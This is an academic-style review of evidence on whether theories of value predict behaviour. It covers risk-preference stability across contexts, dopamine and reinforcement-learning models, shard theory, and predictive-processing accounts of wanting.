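If a household judges all financial risks by one utility function for money, its insurance choices should be consistent with each other. Suppose it pays $30 a year to reduce its deductible (the part of a claim it pays itself) by $250. If it has a one-in-twenty chance of claiming each year, the lower deductible saves it $12.50 a year on average. An economist can use this choice to work out a range for how sharply the household's utility function curves. Its choice on a second policy gives another range, and the two should overlap.

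In *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) tested whether households show the same risk preferences when they choose deductibles for car and home insurance. They rejected the hypothesis of a single stable preference, and many households looked more risk averse about their homes than about their cars. Their calculation assumes that households maximise expected utility and know their own chance of a claim. A household that overestimates the risk of a burst pipe will appear more risk averse when it insures its home, even if its attitude to money is the same.

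Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, used a weaker standard. They asked whether employees who took less risk than their colleagues in one decision also took less in others. The employees had chosen their level of cover for five kinds of insurance and decided how to invest their retirement savings. The researchers found an important common component across the insurance choices, but a considerably weaker link between those choices and the retirement investments. They estimated that up to 30% of the employees made choices that could be consistent across all six decisions.

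These results are compatible, because people can keep their rank in caution from one kind of choice to another even when their utility curves change. A man can be among the most cautious people in his office about both his teeth and his pension, and still need a different curve for each. This matters a great deal for a theory of value, because expected utility forecasts are calculated from the curve.

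Preferences measured in the laboratory have carried over to other choices less well than those measured from insurance records. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questionnaires about the person's own attitudes, some were paid tasks such as gambles, and some asked how often the person did risky things such as smoking. The questionnaires shared a general factor that was also related to how often people reported doing risky things, and it was stable over six months in a smaller group who were retested. The questionnaires correlated only weakly with the paid tasks. The link between attitudes and habits may be inflated because people reported both themselves, so someone who likes to appear daring could score higher on both.

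### Lotteries, surveys and advice

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, replaced self-reported habits with something closer to a decision. They preregistered two experiments and kept 547 of the 840 participants after checks for attention, comprehension and the use of AI to write answers. Everyone completed two standard measures:

- a survey of 30 questions about how likely they were to do things such as disagree with an authority figure or move to a city far from their family
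- three price lists offering a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10 against sure amounts, with a one-in-ten chance of a bonus payment based on their choices

In the first experiment, 254 people each described two risky dilemmas from their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. For each dilemma, they read one reply from a relatively daring language model and one from a more cautious model, then rated their preference from −2 (the cautious reply) to +2 (the daring one). The average rating was −0.45.

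People who scored one point higher on the seven-point survey scale leaned 0.17 points further towards the daring reply. This relationship was barely statistically significant, and the survey explained 1.7% of the variation between people. Lottery choices explained 0.1%, and their slight relationship with the replies ran opposite to the expected direction. In the second experiment, 293 people wrote advice for other people's dilemmas, and neither measure predicted how risky their advice was. Fish and colleagues found a similar difference between the measures in 29 language models. The models' survey answers predicted the riskiness of both the advice they preferred and the advice they gave, while their lottery choices predicted neither.

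For people, this is weak evidence that surveys predict the preference for daring advice and somewhat better evidence that lotteries don't. When someone's survey score is one standard deviation higher, their preference for daring advice differs by roughly 0 to 0.24 points (95% range), compared with −0.15 to 0.08 points for the lotteries. The ranges overlap, so the survey's advantage is uncertain, but the experiment rules out all but a small positive effect for the lotteries.

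The survey questions were also more like the dilemmas people wrote about. A question about moving away from one's family is close to those dilemmas, whereas a 50% chance of $10 is not much like a change of career. Lottery choices may measure something real about small sums of money and still have no bearing on whether someone should leave her job.

### One domain hidden at a time

In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, Aguiar (2026) tested transfer across a much wider set of choices. The data come from an earlier experiment in which 1,000 American adults answered 26 price-list screens. Each screen lists pairs of options, and the answer to be predicted is the row at which a person working down the list switches from one side to the other. Aguiar sorted the screens into eight domains: known risks, unknown odds, lotteries resolved in stages, probability weighting,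 delayed payments, buying and selling prices, losses, and dividing money with someone else.

Aguiar made the predictions with TabFM, a general model from Google trained on synthetic tables, and never adjusted its parameters. For each prediction, the model received some of a person's answers and background details, along with the records of 100 other people, including their answers to the target screen. From those records it could learn, for instance, that people who dislike losses also tend to dislike unknown odds.

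In the main test, Aguiar hid one whole domain for each of 100 people whose answers had not been used to set up the method. The model's predictions were off by 3.54 rows on average, compared with 4.29 for the population median, a reduction of 17%. Aguiar then shuffled the visible answers between people, which kept the overall spread of answers on every screen but combined different people's choices into each "person". The error rose to 4.55 rows, worse than the median. The improvement therefore depended on knowing how the same person had chosen in other domains.

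Aguiar varied what the model received in other tests, and the size of the improvement changed sharply.

| What the model had to work with | Reduction in error against the median |
|---|---|
| The person's other 25 screens, and 100 other people's answers to the target screen | 47% |
| The person's screens from the other seven domains only, and 100 other people's answers to the target screen | 15% |
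| The person's screens from the other seven domains only, and nobody's answers from the target domain | 1% |

The first two rows cover all 1,000 people. The last row comes from an exploratory test on 100 people and uses a slightly different measure of error. On that test, the model did place 32.4% of choices within two rows, compared with 28.1% for the median. Aguiar notes that how the software prepared the data may have worsened the model's predictions.

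The fall from 47% to 15% shows that most of what the model could predict about a person came from similar screens. Even the 15% may overstate how well preferences carry over between areas of life, because at least five of the eight domains involve gambles, and hiding one of those still leaves the model with the others. The model failed most clearly on delayed payments, which are quite unlike gambles, and did worse there than the median.

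The fall from 15% to 1% is a bigger problem for theories of value. A utility function is supposed to link one choice to another. An economist who knows how sharply a person's utility for money curves should be able to predict the price that person would put on an unfamiliar gamble without asking 100 strangers about it. TabFM needed the strangers' answers. It mainly used a statistical association between people's answers in one domain and another, which it learned afresh for each screen.

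Aguiar also checked whether economic theory could provide the missing links. Aguiar gave one version of the model extra training on the choices of simulated people, each of whom followed standard theories with the same underlying parameters in every domain. Another version was trained on the same choices after whole domains had been shuffled between the simulated people. If the theories' links between domains were right and useful, the first version should have predicted real people better, but Aguiar detected no difference.

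### Did one utility function predict everything?

Aguiar's main claim is stronger than the hidden-domain result. It is that a single utility rule can replace most of the network's final calculation, in three steps:

1. TabFM turns the screen, the person's visible answers and the other people's records into 2,048 numbers.
2. One formula, with the same weights for every screen, turns those numbers into an ideal answer between 0 and 1. This is the share of rows on which the person would most like to take the first option.
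3. The utility of each possible switching row falls with its distance from the ideal, so the rule predicts the nearest available row.

This rule predicted 65.8% of choices to within two rows. When Aguiar estimated the weights without any outcomes from the target domain, the figure was still 63.2%. The median scored 40.4%, and TabFM's own output scored 71.0%.

Those percentages come from the 800 people in the training sample, with only one screen hidden at a time, so a person's answers to similar screens could stay visible even when the weights were estimated without the target domain. The model also had 100 other people's answers to the target screen. The 63.2% shows that one set of weights works on TabFM's internal numbers in every domain, but not that anyone could forecast a person's choices in a domain with no data.

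"Utility" also has a weaker meaning here than in expected utility theory. The rule gives no value to a dollar, a month's delay or another person's income. It ranks switching rows by how close they are to a predicted answer, which it gets from the network's state just before the final output. If that state already encodes roughly where someone will switch, a utility function that peaks at that row is bound to look successful. Aguiar accepts that using the rule to judge people's welfare on new menus would also require the model to assign stable values to the options themselves.

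### Noise, or no single preference?

Weak transfer has two obvious explanations. People might have one underlying attitude to risk that short experiments measure badly, or there might be no single attitude to measure.

Noise certainly weakens correlations. If the errors in two measures are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(repeatability of the first × repeatability of the second),

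where repeatability is the correlation between a measure and a repeat of it. The repeatability of prices in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment was only 0.55. If a second measure repeated at 0.8, a perfect underlying relationship between the two would show up as a correlation of only 0.66.

But noise of that size can't explain the weak result for lotteries in Fish and colleagues' experiment. People's lottery choices had a correlation of about −0.03 with their taste in advice, and allowing for sampling error raises that to perhaps 0.09 at most. If the lottery choices have a test-retest reliability of 0.55 and the advice ratings, which rest on only two dilemmas, have a poor one of 0.3, the true correlation could be as high as 0.22, which is still weak.

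Aguiar's results are even harder to explain by noise alone. Answers on similar screens predicted each other well, and accuracy dropped when only answers from other domains were visible, whereas a noisy answer should be a poor predictor of every other answer. The original experiment also measured many attitudes twice, which allows a correction for noise. After that correction, the 12 attitudes that Aguiar could reconstruct had an average correlation of 0.17, ignoring the sign. Economics doesn't require some of these attitudes, such as patience and generosity, to be related, so the average understates how well the risk measures agree. But it is still far below what we would expect if a single trait lay behind most of the answers.

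The screens all share a format, and some people may switch near the middle of any list. That habit would make their answers predictable across domains even if the answers didn't reflect what they value, much as repetition helped Centaur predict people's next choices. Shuffling doesn't expose the problem, because it breaks up a person's habits along with her preferences. Aguiar did find transfer in a second data set of 522 people and 37 tasks that were more varied, where the model's error was 9% below the median's. But many of those tasks measure memory, reasoning or self-control, so the result is weak evidence about values.

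More plausibly, people have several fairly stable attitudes to risk that overlap, and noise makes the overlap look smaller than it is. Some apparent changes in attitude are probably differences in beliefs, as when a household fears burst pipes more than car accidents. Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring each attitude twice in two different formats and asking people what they think the odds are. Until they do, a utility curve estimated from $10 lotteries is reasonable for predicting choices between other small lotteries, but it is a poor guide to how much risk someone would want to take with her house or job.

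## Reinforcement-learning accounts of value

Reinforcement-learning accounts describe how a person learns what her options are worth by trying them, whereas a utility curve estimated from lotteries describes tastes she already has. The central equation of these accounts has correctly predicted how certain brain cells respond to rewards. It has been less successful at predicting human choices, and it doesn't specify what people find rewarding.

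### The learning rule and blocking

The rule is

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − predicted reward).

The part in brackets is the reward prediction error. Suppose a light always comes on just before a drop of juice, the juice counts as a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. The light starts with a value of 0. On the first pairing the error is 1, so the light's value rises to 0.2. On the second the error is 0.8, so the value rises to 0.36. After 20 pairings the value is about 0.99, and further pairings barely change it.

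In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that when several cues appear together, the predicted reward is the sum of their values. This implies an effect called blocking. Suppose the light already predicts the juice fully and an experimenter adds a tone. The prediction is 1 + 0 and the reward is 1, so the error is zero and the tone gains no value, however often the juice follows the light and tone together. The table gives the tone's value in this case and in two others.

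| Pairings of light and tone with juice | Light fully trained beforehand | Light also new | Light also new, but each cue has its own separate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

If each cue had its own prediction error, training the light first would not affect learning about the tone, so blocking depends on adding the cues' values together. Leon Kamin had already reported blocking in rats, and Rescorla and Wagner wanted their rule to explain it, so the theory was based partly on rats' behaviour. A 2016 paper by Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to replicate blocking, so the effect is less dependable than textbooks suggest.

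Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later extended the rule so that learning happens from moment to moment instead of once per pairing. In their version, known as temporal-difference learning,

error = reward now + γ × value of this moment − value of the previous moment,

where γ is slightly below 1 because later rewards count for less. The learner then adjusts the previous moment's value by the learning rate times this error. Take γ = 0.9, a light that arrives without warning, and juice one step later. After training, the light is worth 1 and the moment before it is worth about 0. The errors are then:

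- **When the light appears:** 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9
- **When the juice arrives:** 1 + 0 − 1 = 0
- **If the juice fails to arrive:** 0 + 0 − 1 = −1

### Predictions about dopamine neurons

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in the monkey midbrain follow this pattern. Before training, the neurons fired a burst when juice arrived. After training, they fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped at about the moment it was due.

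Schultz's laboratory had recorded dopamine neurons before anyone applied Sutton and Barto's equation to the recordings. The match between the two is partly a prediction by Worrall's test, because Sutton and Barto hadn't used dopamine recordings to build their equation. But the idea that dopamine carries the prediction error came from those recordings, so the same recordings couldn't also test it.

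Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Schultz ran a proper test in 2001, using blocking. Monkeys first learned that one picture led to juice and another led to nothing. The experimenters then added a new picture to each and gave juice after both pairs. The two new pictures came before juice equally often, but the juice was a surprise only after the pair with the previously unrewarded picture. When the experimenters showed the new pictures alone, the monkeys licked in anticipation mainly at the one from that pair, and their dopamine neurons responded to it much more strongly than to the other, "blocked" picture. If the neurons had tracked only how often a picture came before juice, they should have responded equally to both.

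Prediction error is not the only possible explanation for blocking. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) describes a family of theories in which how fast an animal learns about a cue depends on how much it attends to that cue. In one of these theories, animals attend to reliable predictors. An animal shown a reliable picture together with a redundant one would therefore learn little about the redundant one.

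In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether dopamine causes learning by creating the error artificially. They trained rats on a cue that predicted sugar water, then added a second cue, which should have been blocked. In some rats, they used light to activate dopamine neurons just as the sugar water arrived. In the earlier example, adding 0.5 to an error of zero would raise the new cue's value by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on the first pairing. The rats stimulated at that moment responded more to the second cue when it later appeared alone. Rats that received the same stimulation between trials did not, so a general boost to activity can't explain the result. The experiment shows that a burst of dopamine at the right moment can cause learning, but it doesn't establish what natural bursts represent.

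Will Dabney and colleagues tested a more unusual prediction in 2020. They started from a machine-learning method in which a program keeps many predictions of the same reward, some optimistic and some pessimistic. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A unit that learns equally fast from rewards above and below its prediction settles on 5. One that learns three times as fast from rewards above its prediction settles on 7.5, where the upward and downward adjustments balance, and one that learns three times as fast from rewards below its prediction settles on 2.5. A reward of 6 is then lower than the optimistic unit predicted but higher than the other two predicted.

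If dopamine neurons work this way, they should have different reversal points, meaning the reward size at which a neuron's response changes from a dip to a burst. Under the ordinary rule, all the neurons should share one reversal point, apart from noise. In recordings from mice that received seven sizes of reward, Dabney and colleagues found a spread too consistent to be noise. They also found that neurons with high reversal points tended to amplify good surprises relative to bad ones, as the method requires. This second finding is more persuasive, because reversal points could differ for many reasons. The recordings already existed, but nobody had used them to design the method.

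### Learning backwards from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that dopamine only sometimes resembles a prediction error. They proposed that an animal learns by working out what preceded a reward, rather than what will follow a cue, as in the standard account. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) gives the core calculation, which subtracts the average strength of the animal's memory of the cue from its strength at moments of reward. If the memory has a strength of 0.8 when rewards arrive and 0.1 on average, the backward association is 0.7.

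The two accounts make different predictions about mice that receive drops of sugar water at random times. If dopamine signals prediction error, the response to each drop should stay level or shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead the response grew, as the backward-learning model predicted. Jeong and colleagues ran a series of such tests, and their model did better overall. In its simplest form, temporal-difference learning implies that the dopamine signal moves gradually from the reward back to the cue. Jeong and colleagues looked for this movement in one of their tests and did not find it, but Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported such a movement in mice in the same year.

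Lechen Qian and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two accounts. They taught mice that an odour predicted a reward, then gave extra rewards between trials. For some mice the extra rewards came without warning, and for others a different odour announced them. Suppose half of all rewards are now extras. The memory of the first odour has a strength of 0.8 at the original rewards and 0.1 at the extras, an average of 0.45, so its backward association falls from 0.7 to 0.35 in both groups. A forward-looking learner should respond less to the first odour when the extras are unannounced, because they raise its expectation of reward between trials and the odour then adds less to it. Announced extras leave that expectation low. The mice's responses to the first odour fell more when the extra rewards were unannounced, as the forward-looking account predicts.

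*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), which defends the backward-learning model, calls that conclusion premature. It suggests that mice may treat two odours that both precede sugar as partly the same cue, so each announced reward would help to maintain the old association. This may be right, but the assumption was added after the result. An experiment could test it by using two very different cues, such as an odour and a flash. If the assumption is right, announced extra rewards should then weaken the response more. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng and Jeong, 2024) also supports the backward-learning model. It found dopamine changes that a model of causal learning captured better than a standard reinforcement-learning model.

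In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice for about an hour a day to associate a short tone with sugar water. One group got 50 pairings a day with a minute between trials, and the other got six with ten minutes between trials. If the learning rate were fixed at 0.03, the tone's value after one day would be 0.78 in the first group and 0.17 in the second.

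| | One minute between trials | Ten minutes between trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings before the dopamine response to the tone emerged | 36 | 3.6 |
| Pairings before the mice licked in anticipation | 94 | 8.8 |

The second group learned about ten times as much from each pairing, so both groups learned in about the same total time. (The figure of 94 excludes two mice that never learned.) Learning per pairing also differed by a factor of ten between mice with gaps of half a minute and mice with gaps of five minutes. In an experiment with electric shocks, tripling the gap reduced the number of pairings needed by two thirds.

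The standard rule can fit all these results if the learning rate is a free parameter set separately for each group, but the rule does not predict the tenfold difference. Burke and colleagues show that the backward-learning model explains the pattern, though they also call the proportional relationship surprising. That relationship therefore counts more as evidence against a fixed learning rate than as a successful prediction of the backward-learning model.

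### Do the parameters belong to the person?

To apply the learning rule to people's choices, researchers add a rule that turns values into choice probabilities, with a parameter for how consistently someone picks the higher-valued option. They often treat the fitted parameters as traits, describing one person as a fast learner and another as insensitive to punishment. If the parameters are traits, a person's values for them should be similar across tasks.

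Maria Eckstein and colleagues checked this in 2022, in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*. They had 291 people aged 8 to 30 complete three learning tasks in one session and fitted learning models to each task. The parameter for noisy or exploratory choice carried over between tasks to some extent, though less than the method's precision would have allowed. Learning rates showed no sign of carrying over, and some changed with age in opposite directions in different tasks.

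A sensible person learns quickly when the best option keeps changing and slowly when feedback is merely unreliable, so her learning rate should differ between tasks, and this difference doesn't refute the learning rule. But we can't use a rate measured in one task to predict her choices in another without a further theory of how the rate depends on the setting. The link that Burke and colleagues found between learning rate and time could be part of such a theory, at least for mice.

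Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, raises the more basic possibility that people in these experiments aren't doing reinforcement learning at all. She analysed seven datasets from 594 people. In the main version of the task, participants learned which of three keys was correct for each of two to six pictures, shown one at a time. People can remember the answers for two pictures, but six are too many to hold in memory, and researchers had assumed that a slower reinforcement-learning process then takes over.

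Collins tested that assumption by looking at people's mistakes. Suppose key 2 is correct for the cat, and someone has pressed key 1 twice and learned that it was wrong. Reinforcement learning lowers the value of key 1, so her next mistake should usually be key 3. People with few pictures to learn avoided their old mistakes. With six pictures, that tendency disappeared in four of the five data sets that tested this number. Late in learning, participants in two data sets repeated old mistakes more often than they made new ones. Every combination of memory and reinforcement learning that Collins tried predicted that people would keep avoiding old mistakes.

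Collins's alternative replaces reinforcement learning with habit. Each time a person presses a key for a picture, the link between the two grows stronger, whether the press was right or wrong. By itself, this process never does better than chance. It works well when combined with even a limited memory, because remembering leads the person to press the correct key often enough for habit to strengthen that link. When she simulated a simple choice between two options, the habit process looked much like reinforcement learning. Many standard experiments use this kind of choice, so their results can't distinguish the two.

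The failed prediction about mistakes is stronger evidence than the success of the habit model, because Collins developed that model after seeing the pattern. The habit model also fitted best in the seventh data set, where feedback was unreliable, but that set had only 34 people. A model that combines all three processes can reproduce the mistakes too, although it fits less well. Collins therefore concludes only that she found no evidence of standard reinforcement learning in these tasks.

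*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) reports a related result from an automated search for models. It covers an experiment in which people repeatedly chose among four keys for between 1 and 100 points. In the resulting model, the latest reward replaces the chosen key's old value, while the values of the other three keys drift towards the recent average reward. The model therefore predicts that a large reward just now makes a person repeat her choice, but that large rewards further back make her switch. Under the ordinary rule, a large reward from a key makes her more likely to choose it again, however far back it was.

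### Steering choices with a schedule of rewards

A learning model that describes people accurately should also be useful for influencing them. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) turned this idea into a contest in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A participant chooses between two buttons 100 times and earns a cent whenever the chosen button has a reward waiting. Entrants decide when the rewards appear, but must assign exactly 25 to each button over the session. The winner is the entry that gets people to choose a target button most often, whereas the prediction contests on gambles score forecasts.

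Entrants could base their schedules on a mathematical model or on intuition. Dan and Loewenstein first simulated a participant who follows Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning model, to show why the choice of model matters.

| How the schedule was designed | Simulated choices of the target button |
|---|---|
| Intuition: target's rewards first, the other button's last | 55% |
| Fixed in advance, using the correct model | 64% |
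| Fixed in advance, using a different model | 53% |
| Adjusted after each choice, using the correct model | 70% |
| Adjusted after each choice, using a different model | 52% |

This is a demanding test of a model. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, and a designer searches for the one with the largest predicted effect. Such a search tends to find schedules whose effects the model overestimates, so a model can fit ordinary data well and still produce a schedule that works less well than predicted. But the score also depends on how skilfully the designer searches.

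The results for real people appeared in 2025. AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition* reports that the best of the schedules fixed in advance came from a model called CATIE and significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and on intuition. CATIE simulates a person who sometimes explores, sometimes repeats the last choice, sometimes follows a trend, and otherwise relies on what happened after similar runs of events in the past.

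In the other track, programs could adjust the rewards after each choice. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, built the winning program on the intuition that people like regularity. It rewarded every second press of the target button at first, then every third, then every fourth and fifth. Trying the other button interrupted the pattern. The program placed that button's rewards where someone committed to the target would miss them, or held them back until the final trials. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, and the program beat the other entries in its track. The reported differences imply about 65% for the best fixed schedule, but that comparison is uneven because the program could react to each person.

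Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest that models based only on learning from reward may be incomplete. The contest result alone doesn't establish that people value regularity. Because the program hid the other button's rewards, most people got less reward per press from that button, and an ordinary reinforcement learner would also have come to avoid it. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate an attraction to patterns from other motives, such as a wish for control. Still, both winning entries used sensitivity to patterns, which plain Q-learning lacks, and this is some evidence that reward learning alone is not enough.

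The participants' choices were a poor guide to their interests. They were all trying to earn money, but those who faced the winning program earned no more than they would have by pressing at random. Those who divided their presses fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

### From a learning signal to a value

The dopamine experiments are the strongest predictive successes in this literature, but they are evidence about how animals learn to expect rewards rather than why they value them. The experimenters already knew that thirsty monkeys want juice. They varied what predicted the juice, and the equation took the reward as given. The same learning rule would work equally well for an animal that wanted something else. Predictive-processing accounts try to fill this gap by deriving value from prediction itself.

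There is also evidence that dopamine signals teach animals more than how good a cue is. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue just after a reward instead of before it. Animals learned to associate the cue with that particular reward, and suppressing dopamine neurons as the reward gave way to the cue abolished this association. They conclude that dopamine acts as a general teaching signal and not as a value signal. In experiments by Pan, stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of reward was enough to make animals seek the reward, but using the stimulation in place of a cue was not. This counts against the idea that a burst of dopamine itself signals that something valuable is coming.

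An animal's needs can also change a cue's value without any new learning. In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge trained rats to associate a lever with an unpleasantly salty squirt of water, and the rats learned to turn away from the lever. When the researchers then deprived the rats of salt, the rats approached the lever at once, before they had tasted the water in their new state. A learner that only stores past prediction errors would have had to taste the water again first.

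Even if people follow the learning rule, fitting it to their choices doesn't fully reveal their rewards. The usual choice rule is the logit formula that McFadden applied to commuters, with each option's value multiplied by the person's consistency. Doubling every reward and halving the consistency leaves every predicted choice the same. The same choices could therefore come from someone who cares a great deal or from someone who cares half as much but is twice as consistent.

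Some researchers nevertheless use the rule to measure what people want. *What do we actually want to experience?* (2025) had participants choose between abstract images, with each choice leading to a picture, and fitted Q-learning to the choices to infer how rewarding the pictures were. This method can reveal preferences that people wouldn't report, but it depends on the learning model being right. If someone repeats a choice partly out of habit, as Collins found people do, the method will attribute the repetition to the picture's reward and overestimate how much the person wanted to see it.

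### Shard theory

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a theory that goes all the way from reinforcement learning to human values. They wanted to understand how values form in people in order to learn how they might form in AI systems. Their shard theory rests on three assumptions about the brain:

- Most of its circuits start out close to random and learn from experience.
- It learns to predict what it will sense.
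- It strengthens whatever thinking led to a reward, using a simple set of innate rewards.

On this view, a value is a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those where rewards shaped it. A toddler who reaches for juice and enjoys the taste becomes more likely to reach for juice when she sees it. As she learns more about the world, the same influence can make her plan a trip to the kitchen. An adult has many shards, which favor different actions depending on the circumstances. Pope and Turner argue that people care more about a child drowning in front of them than about one far away because helping a child has mostly felt rewarding face to face.

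A reader of their essay asked for predictions that an experiment could prove false. They answered that the best way to falsify the theory is through its assumptions. It would fail if the brain did no reinforcement learning, and it would be largely wrong if evolution had built most human values as separate modules. They said the theory as a whole is difficult to test because a person's shards depend on her entire history of rewards. They added that the theory wasn't "ruling out wide swaths of values or actions", and shouldn't, since people have such varied values.

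Evidence against shard theory's assumptions counts against the theory, but evidence for them supports it only weakly. The dopamine findings can't favour shard theory over a rival that also assumes reinforcement learning, only over theories that predict something else. A theory that allows almost any set of values has very low restrictiveness unless its supporters can say which values follow from which history.

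The essay does try to show that the theory rules something out. It considers the invented claim that sunflowers make people timid and finds no past rewards that could have produced such a shard, so the theory implies that the claim is false. Another reader suggested that people associate sunflowers with calm places away from work and the city, and that this might have produced a shard linking nature with timidity. The suggestion is far-fetched, but the theory doesn't exclude it because it has no rule for which experiences count as similar.

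A third reader asked what shards add to ordinary neural-network learning. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has one part that represents the position, another that proposes moves and a third that estimates how good the position is. Shard theory seems to replace the third part with a collection of shards. But neural networks often learn to respond differently in different contexts, so we would already expect an AlphaGo-like brain to have values that depend on the situation. If so, the simpler idea can account for everything shard theory gets right.

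Some of the evidence that bears on the theory is unfavourable. Twin studies suggest that political values are about 40% heritable, which critics regard as incompatible with a brain that learns nearly everything from scratch. The theory's defenders replied that genes could alter how the brain learns without specifying what it values. This is possible, but in Lakatos's terms it is an adjustment to the protective belt, and it would need to predict something new to count as progress. Readers also raised the salt-deprived rats, and mothers who begin caring for their young immediately after their first birth. The defenders conceded that theories positing more innate machinery predict both results better. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles well-established forms of conditioning, but objects that it neglects top-down influences on learning,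 which may make values less tied to particular situations.

A direct test would need a known history of rewards. Researchers could, for example, reward two groups of people for the same generous act, each group in a different setting, and then observe both groups in a third setting. They would have to register in advance how similar the third setting is to each of the first two, and how much more generous they expect one group to be as a result. To support shard theory specifically, the predicted result would also have to be one that an ordinary context-sensitive network would not produce.

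## Predictive-processing accounts of value

Predictive-processing accounts try to explain behavior without the rewards that reinforcement-learning models take as given. On these accounts, when a person wants to be warm, her brain predicts warmth, and she turns on the heating to make the prediction come true. The same few equations can describe almost anything she might do, so they are hard to test.

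### How a preference becomes a prediction

In this literature, surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a person's internal model gives to what she senses. A brain usually can't calculate it directly, because too many hidden causes could lie behind one sensation. The theory therefore has the brain reduce free energy, which is easier to compute and is never smaller than the surprise. For a sensation o and hidden states s,

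free energy = average of [ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)],

where P is the person's model, Q is her current belief about the hidden states, and the average uses the probabilities in Q.

Suppose that, under a woman's model, her room is 80% likely to be warm and otherwise cold, and she shivers 10% of the time in a warm room and 90% of the time in a cold one. She shivers. Under her model, that had a probability of 0.26, so the surprise is 1.35. If she goes on believing that the room is 80% likely to be warm, her free energy is 1.86. Changing to the correct belief, a 69% chance that the room is cold, lowers it to 1.35, and no other belief about the room can lower it further. But if she acts by turning on the heating and stops shivering, her new sensation has a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of only 0.30.

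She could also get a 0.74 probability of shivering without changing the heating, by revising her model to expect a cold room 80% of the time. A theory of wanting therefore needs some expectations that experience doesn't revise. *The neurobiology of functional neurological disorders characterised by impaired awareness* describes such expectations as an implicit model of "how life should unfold", departures from which motivate an organism to learn, move or eat. *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency* explains how this could work for movement. The brain predicts the sensations it would have if the arm were already in its new position, and blocks any update to that prediction. The reflexes then move the arm until the sensations match.

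### Choosing between two heaters

Active inference is the part of predictive processing that deals with action. To plan, a person has to evaluate sensations she hasn't had yet, so the theory scores each plan by its expected free energy:

expected free energy = −(average log probability of the outcomes under her preferences) − (expected information gain).

The first term is goal-seeking, and it is smallest for plans that lead to the outcomes she "expects" in the sense of wanting them. The second is information-seeking and measures how much the plan should change her beliefs about hidden states. She tends to choose the plan with the lowest total.

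Suppose the woman is staying in a cottage with two heaters. The old one works 70% of the time, at random. The new one is equally likely to always work or never work. Her preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to warmth and 0.1 to cold.

| | Old heater | New heater |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of warmth | 70% | 50% |
| Goal-seeking term | 0.76 | 1.20 |
| Information gained | 0 | 0.69 |
| Expected free energy | 0.76 | 0.51 |

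She should lean towards the new heater, although it is less likely to warm her tonight, because she will learn whether it works by trying it. If the probability of each plan is proportional to e^(−expected free energy), she tries the new heater 56% of the time. If she prefers warmth more strongly, with probabilities of 0.99 for warmth and 0.01 for cold, the expected free energy is 1.39 for the old heater and 1.61 for the new one, so she should lean towards the old one.

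A reinforcement learner can make exactly the same choices if it receives a reward of 2.2 for warmth, nothing for cold, and a bonus equal to the information gained. The old heater is then worth 1.54 and the new one 1.79. The difference is the same as before, so the choice probabilities are too. This works for any set of rewards, because they can be turned into preferences by raising e to the power of each reward and rescaling the results to add up to one.

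Ratoff has argued that predictive processing undermines the usual separation between an agent's goals and its intelligence, but *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022) disputes this. The conversion of goals into preferred probabilities supports the paper's position, since changing those probabilities can give the agent a different goal while leaving everything else the same.

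The example's result also depends on an unstated modelling decision, which the two formulas don't settle. The table counts only what she learns about the heaters, but by using the old heater she also learns whether the room will be warm tonight. If the modeller treats the room's temperature as a hidden state, using the old heater provides an additional 0.61 of information. Its expected free energy falls to 0.15, while the new heater's stays at 0.51, so the theory now favours the old one.

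### The principle and the models

The free-energy principle is the claim that perception, learning and action in all organisms can be described as minimising free energy. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), who include the principle's originator, Friston, concede in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* that it "can arguably describe any observed biological data by its construction". They also cite a theorem that any system minimising a cost function under uncertainty can be viewed as doing Bayesian inference. The fact that a set of choices can be described this way is therefore no evidence that people value anything in particular.

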